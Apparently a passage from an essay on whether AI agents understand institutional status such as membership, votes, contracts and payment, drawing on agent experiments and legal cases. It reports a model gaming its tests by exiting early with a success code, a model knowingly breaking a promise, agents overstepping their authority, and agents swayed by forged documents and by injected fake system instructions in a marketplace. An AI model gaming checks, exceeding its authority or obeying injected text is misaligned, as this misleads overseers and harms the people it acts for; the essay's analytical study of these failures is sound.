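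These cases would make good test questions for a learner because the framework determines what happens in each. The game of Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber designed so that changing the rules is a move, is messier. Players argue even about what the starting rules allow. For example, an article on the Agora Wiki accepts, with some reservations, that a rule can amend or repeal itself without the players adopting a new proposal. In Suber's version, a player acts as judge when others disagree about whether a move is legal. An agent rewarded for winning would therefore have a reason to learn to persuade judges, which is a real institutional skill but not the same as understanding the rules.

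### A test that changes only what counts

A rule change in Baba Is You often alters just one thing, such as whether the player can walk through walls. The argument for a separate status depends on changes that alter many things at once. A better test would therefore give a status several grounds and several consequences, change only the grounds, and check whether the agent still applies all the consequences.

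Suppose agents live in a simulated club. They can become members by paying a fee, winning a nomination or inheriting a place. Members' votes count, and members may borrow tools, may bring guests and must work one day a month. The agents' observations include no variable for membership. Training by reward continues until an agent correctly handles all 12 combinations of a way to join and a consequence of membership.

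The designer then adds a fourth ground, completing a course, and lets the agent see a graduate borrow a tool. The test is whether the agent expects the graduate's vote to count, the graduate's guest to get in and the monthly duty to apply. An agent that guessed yes or no each time would get all three right with a probability of 1/8. An agent that had stored the combinations separately would need a lesson for each. Only the tested agent's first choices matter, because it then receives rewards for the new cases and can learn them one by one.

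But an agent that sees a graduate borrow a tool can't tell from that alone whether the club has made graduates members or only let them borrow tools. The lawmakers in Boella and van der Torre's example could likewise permit people to enter a fenced field without changing its status as property. The agent needs another cue, such as a red notice whenever the club changes who is a member and a blue one whenever it changes a single permission. It would have to learn what the colours mean from earlier changes in training. The notices must not identify the members, because the designer would then be supplying the status.

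With two kinds of change, the test can catch two kinds of mistake:

| What the club changes | What should follow for graduates | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the course counts as joining | All four consequences | An agent that learns each consequence separately |
| Graduates may borrow tools | Borrowing only | An agent that extends every change to everything |

The designer could also test the opposite change, in which a nomination no longer makes anyone a member, and check that all four consequences stop for new nominees. As with the unsigned orders, it would help to include an act that is valid but forbidden. For example, new members might be forbidden to vote in their first month, although their votes would still count. An agent that tracked membership correctly should expect a graduate's early vote both to count and to bring a penalty.

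Passing the test would be good evidence that an agent represents status, but the agent might still track membership only because it predicts reward. A language model might also pass because it had read about clubs before it was trained by reward. Nonsense names for the roles and acts, like those in the invented statutes, would remove some of that help. Testing the same model before and after its training in the club would show how much the reward had added.

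## Language-model agents that vote, contract and pay

A language model learns to write about votes, contracts and payments before anyone trains it by reward. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which includes statutes, minutes of meetings and complaints about unpaid bills. They then adjust it, partly by reinforcement learning. If an agent built on such a model strikes a good bargain, the reward training may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

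Searle thought that his dog could not vote because voting requires something close to a human language. If he is right, a language model may have the language needed to vote, but it may have learned that language from text rather than from reward.

### Separating language from reward

The most direct comparison tests the same model before and after reward training. Suppose researchers run the membership test in the simulated club once with ordinary words like "member" and once with invented ones. They also train another copy of the model with the rewards shuffled at random, so that it gets as much practice in the club but can learn nothing from the rewards. With made-up figures, the share of correct answers might look like this:

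| Version of the model | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 85% | 20% |
| After training with shuffled rewards | 86% | 25% |
| After training with real rewards | 90% | 75% |

The model was already good with ordinary words before training, so reward explains little of its success there. With invented words, the real rewards added 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points. A model trained only on text may continue a question instead of answering it, so researchers would have to show it some solved examples first. Otherwise, they could mistake trouble with the format for ignorance of the rule.

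The tests of o3 checkpoints by Højmark and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but they measured whether the model kept its promise, not whether it could tell a promise from a prediction or a joke. They show that reward changed what the model did with promises, though the model may have learned from text what a promise is.

Another approach uses rules that no model can have read about. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes experiments with 48 "silly" norms, which a simulated community enforces during debates. Some use made-up words. Others, such as writing more than 400 words, come from a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The model never receives the instruction and has to infer it from the community's behavior. *Reading the Room* concludes that any model following such a norm must have learned it during the experiment.

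This is a good way to rule out knowledge of the particular norm, but the model could still rely on what it has read about communities in general, such as that people who get scolded have usually broken a rule. The 400-word norm is also regulative, since a shorter speech is still a speech. To make it constitutive, the community could count only speeches of more than 400 words as contributions to the debate and carry on as if nobody had given the others. The model would then have to work out that a short speech doesn't count, even though nobody criticises it.

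The shop and market trials of 2025 and 2026 do not separate the two sources, because they used models that had already finished training and did not train them further on the results. The trials are still useful for finding out what agents do with institutional vocabulary when money is involved.

### An election in an office shop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran it and had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive.

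The staff held a vote on what to call the chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take the post back and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen.

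Claudius made two mistakes. It counted votes without evidence that people had cast them. It also treated support for a name as support for a person, although the staff were only deciding what to call an agent that already had the job. In Searle's terms, the messages (X) could count as votes on the name, but nothing in the context (C) made them count as votes for an officer (Y).

Another incident involved both power and permission. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. Claudius dropped the idea and said it would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. Its lack of authority is a reason to doubt that it made a job offer at all, whereas the minimum wage is a rule that even an employer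 with full authority could break.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, made a similar mistake. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent saw a problem until somebody told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan.

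In both cases the agents could apply the rule once somebody mentioned it, but they failed to notice, while making a friendly deal, that a question of authority or law had come up. Ordinary tests miss this problem because an examiner who asks "Does Claudius have the authority to hire?" has already raised the issue for the agent.

Agents that accept corrections so readily are also easy to fool. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop in their newsroom, the agents received an official-looking but obviously AI-generated document stating that the board had voted to suspend the chief executive's approval powers. Seymour Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything in the shop became free. The agents seem to have understood what a board vote would do, but they failed to check whether one had taken place.

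These incidents come from a free-form experiment in which many customers were trying to trick the agents, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary business. Anthropic reports that the shop became much better at normal sales in the second phase and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so it is impossible to say how much the newer models contributed.

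Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice rather than like a business. If so, that training made the agents worse at this job. Comparing the same model before and after the training would test this.

The title of chief executive had little effect by itself. Seymour Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale. A possible explanation is that a label like "manager" is too abstract to guide an agent without a description of the role's values, responsibilities and limits, as Gürcan and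 Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*. They would keep norms and commitments in separate structures outside the language model, since they do not expect the model to retain them all.

The shop somewhat supports that last idea. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It compares procedures to institutional memory that keeps employees from making common mistakes. This favours the institutional view, although a procedure for checking prices would not have stopped Claudius from electing Mihir. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

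### Finding out who has authority

In both the forged board decision and the false report of votes, an agent has to judge whose word counts. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of this problem in *Normative Modules*. They placed an agent that used GPT-4 as a newcomer in Skymeadow, a simulated farming village where people could harvest any of five fruits. The researchers told the agents that the village would do better if everyone harvested the same crop, although the simulation did not include this benefit. Chieftains announced at the start of each round which crop to harvest, and villagers could criticise each other's choices. The researchers asked the newcomer to be a good citizen, but did not tell it which chieftain, if any, had authority.

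The other villagers were simple programs with fixed behaviour. In one experiment, they all ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed her. In another, they followed only one of several chieftains. Every chieftain's announcements sounded equally official, so the newcomer had to watch how the villagers responded to learn which one had authority.

Sarkar and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one that had an extra component, the normative module. Before the agent acts, the module asks the language model whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then uses a standard method, the Weighted Majority Algorithm, to learn which chieftain best predicts the community's criticism. In the usual form of this method, every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies that adviser's weight by a fixed fraction. With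 a fraction of one half, a chieftain who is wrong three times has a weight of

1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

If two of three chieftains have each been wrong three times and the third has always been right, the third has 1/(1 + ⅛ + ⅛) = 80% of the total weight.

In the village with several chieftains, the agent with the module followed the right one at least 90% of the time in every version of the experiment. The ordinary agent often failed to settle on the right crop, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. In the village with the ignored chieftain, the ordinary agent kept obeying her much of the time. The agent with the module almost completely stopped obeying her when it had five other villagers around it, but not when it had only one. The researchers repeated each trial only three times.

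The weights work as a simple status representation because they are attached to chieftains rather than crops. If the village's real leader switched from apples to plums, the agent could switch too without learning anything new. An agent that had only learned "apples bring no criticism" would have to start again. But the designers built into the module the possibility that such authorities exist and the questions to ask about them. The agent also learned from the villagers' criticism during the experiment, while its language model stayed the same.

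On this account, a chieftain has authority if her announcements predict what people will criticise. This fits the incentive view. Predicting criticism is enough for a newcomer who wants to avoid trouble, but it would not have been enough in the newsroom, where the agents needed to know whether a decision came from a body whose authority they already accepted. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look closely at what makes agents comply or punish.

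### Four markets, one of them real

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They had no fixed protocol for making a deal, so they had to reach agreement in ordinary language. In the real market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

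The people then met and handed over the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned. One agent had offered a free day with its user's dog. The agent that accepted invented details about its own life, such as having recently moved house, but the agreement still counted, and the people met with the dog as arranged.

The experiment also had three other markets that were not real. The same people had agents in all four, but they would exchange only the goods sold in the real one, and they learned which it was only after completing a survey. In one market, an agent agreed to sell a broken folding bike for $65. In another, the same seller's agent agreed to sell it to the same buyer for $38. Both agreements had the same form, but at most one could commit anyone to handing over a bike. As in Anscombe's example of the amateur film, the difference lay in the circumstances.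 An agreement was a sale because Anthropic had chosen its market as the real one, and nothing in the wording of the deal revealed that choice.

Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, since they rated their deals 4.06 on average on a scale where 4 meant fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05.

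An agent that negotiates badly can still make a deal, so these differences measure negotiating skill, not whether the agent understood what a deal is. Both models made agreements that people could recognise and carry out. The trial also didn't test whether agents keep their agreements, because the humans handed over the goods.

An agent's success in making a deal may reveal little about its legal status. An employee told her agent that it could buy something for itself for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in the office "on behalf of Claude". The agent negotiated the purchase just as it would have for a human, but property law, not the negotiation, determines whether it can own the balls.

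### Paying the first bidder

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both customers and businesses. An agent can do five things: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment and receive messages. A customer's agent completes a transaction by sending a payment that includes the number of the proposal it accepts, and writing "I'll take it" is not enough. The constitutive rule, that such a payment counts as a purchase, is therefore in the software, as proponents of the institutional view recommend.

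Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating. The benefit from a purchase was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, *V* is $40. Buying them for $18 at a restaurant with everything the customer asked for gives 40 − 18 = 22, while buying them at the same price from one without outdoor seating gives −18.

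When a search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But all the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, strongly preferred whichever proposal arrived first. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better meal or a lower price. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced the benefit to customers, by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

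Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some falsely claimed a Michelin Guide listing or a James Beard Award nomination. Others added text to their descriptions that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating businesses. Both tricks rely on forged status, because a restaurant cannot nominate itself for an award or issue instructions to its customers' agents, just as the newsroom's document could not suspend a chief executive.

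The software recorded these payments like any others. In many legal systems, a buyer can undo a contract that resulted from fraud, but this market had no action for refunds or cancellation. An agent trained by reward in this market would lose money when deceived, but could never learn that a sale might be valid until someone sets it aside.

### Three ways to fail

When an agent leaves a bill unpaid, it may have misunderstood what payment is, or it may have understood perfectly well and kept the money. A third possibility is that it made the bill look paid. All three leave the supplier without the money, but they call for different remedies:

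| Failure | What the agent does with a $50 bill | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what counts | Writes "I have paid" and believes that this settles the debt | Explaining what counts as payment |
| Breaking a known obligation | Recognises the debt but keeps the money | A penalty, or training that gives debts more weight |
| Producing the sign without the substance | Marks the bill "paid" in the accounts | Checking the bank transfer and not only the accounts |

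**Misjudging what counts.** Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation had no procedure for closing it, so the attempt was what J. L. Austin calls a misfire, and the fee was still due. As a result, the agent mistook the next valid charges for a crime and tried to contact the FBI.

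The clearest case of an agent breaking a known obligation is the o3 transcript from Højmark and colleagues, in which the model described its plan as a broken promise before carrying it out. Bansal and colleagues found that Qwen3-14b, a small model, criticised its own wrong actions while performing them and sometimes stopped without paying. They attribute this to confusion about its role and limited reasoning ability, so it is weak evidence that the model knew what it owed. Seymour Cash's generosity may not have been a breach, because a chief executive who can make a rule can often make exceptions to it.

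*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model being trained by reinforcement learning to write computer programs. The training system tested each program and rewarded the model if the program passed. The model discovered that its program could shut down before all the tests had run and return the code that signals success. The system then recorded a pass, although the program did not do what the task required.

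In this last failure, the training system counted a success code as passing the tests, and passing the tests as completing the task. The model learned that rule exactly. It was wrong only by the standards of the programmers, who used the tests as evidence that a program works, not as the definition of a working program. Reward can therefore teach an agent the constitutive rules for success in the institution that gives the reward, while leaving it ignorant or careless of the rules in the institution the designers had in mind.

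Failures can also overlap. An agent that marks an unpaid bill "paid" may know that it still owes the money. Asking it about another firm's bill, when it has nothing to gain, can help show whether it does. If it says that marking that bill "paid" doesn't settle the debt, it probably didn't misjudge its own. This check is not conclusive, since Claudius could state the rule about hiring and still fail to think of it in time.

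### Sorting rules by kind

An agent that reads a rule book needs to know whether failing to meet a rule makes an act void or merely wrong. Several groups have measured how well programs classify rules, though not always to test this distinction.

Wróblewska, Pieliński and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Analysis of Institutional Design in International Agreements*, used the Institutional Grammar to test whether a program could tell regulative statements from constitutive ones in a UNESCO convention about cultural heritage. One of the convention's regulative statements allows each state to request financial assistance once a year. One of its constitutive statements provides that "international cooperation" includes the exchange of experience. After training on 249 statements, the program had an F1 score of 92% on 84 new ones. F1 is high only if a program finds most statements of a kind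 and rarely mislabels others as that kind.

That program, which was not a language model, used only the frequencies of 70 words and short phrases and had no information about what a state or a request is. Its success suggests that rule-writers word the two kinds of statement differently, at least in this sort of text. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a more sophisticated model understands the distinction.

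Liga and Robaldo, in *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for legal rule classification*, trained GPT-3 to sort 707 provisions of the European Union's data protection law. In the most detailed version of the task, the model labelled each provision as an obligation, a permission, a constitutive rule or no rule. Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, report that its accuracy was above 0.9, about 10% better than earlier methods.

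The labels came from a formal version of the law that contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. There are so many constitutive rules because the formal logic requires them to connect the other rules, so not all of them resemble "a raised hand counts as a vote". A provision received the label "constitutive" only if it contained nothing but constitutive rules. One that both defined a status and imposed a duty was labelled "obligation", so the model could label it correctly without noticing the definition.

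Brandsma and colleagues had the simpler aim of finding the sentences in European Union law that impose a duty on a particular person or body. They warn against relying on the word "shall", because it also appears in sentences that impose no duty on anyone. For example, "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption" makes the decision legally effective from the day it is adopted, which is closer to a constitutive rule. Their grammar-based method reached an accuracy of 0.80, and their method using a language model trained on legal texts reached 0.84.

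Other systems have no category for constitutive rules. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that a small language model, Mistral 7B, correctly labelled 86.9% of 443 rules from institutional policies without any training on such examples. The model mislabelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, which *PolicyKG* attributes to the ambiguity of "may". But the only labels were obligation, permission and prohibition, so the system would have to omit or mislabel a rule that defines who counts as a student.

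Classifying a rule is also easier than writing it in a form that a program can apply. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) examined language models that convert statutes into formal rules. The models' rules looked like expert work but often lost important distinctions, and the models had no stable way to separate a general rule from its subrules. This is a problem for the institutional view, because a designer who used a language model to write the rule book would still need an expert to check it.

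Researchers could learn more by testing whether a model understands a rule's consequences. They could tell it that a will needs two witnesses, then ask what happens to a will with only one and whether the person who wrote it has done anything wrong. A program that counts phrases could not answer, and a model that confused invalid acts with forbidden ones would reveal the confusion in its answers.

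### When an agent's act binds someone else

The law can treat an agent's act as valid regardless of what the agent understands. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it without a human reviewing each step. The parties can agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they have not, an action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose.

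The Model Law also covers actions by an agent that its user did not expect. Suppose a shop's agent offers a $900 machine for $9. The customer can't rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. Both conditions depend on what the people on each side knew or could expect, so nobody has to find out what the agent thought it was doing.

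Singapore's Court of Appeal had already heard such a dispute in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for emergencies. It sold one currency for about 250 times the market rate to customers whose purchases were also automatic. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

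The court held that the trades were binding contracts and that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by cancelling them. Quoine had argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No human had known about the trades when they happened, and the programs could not know anything, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake.

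This approach works best when a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, as B2C2's did. The programmer had chosen the emergency price himself, so the court could ask why. Nobody at Anthropic chose $10 an hour for a security officer. If a language model's offer led to a similar dispute, a court might find that no human had held any belief about it.
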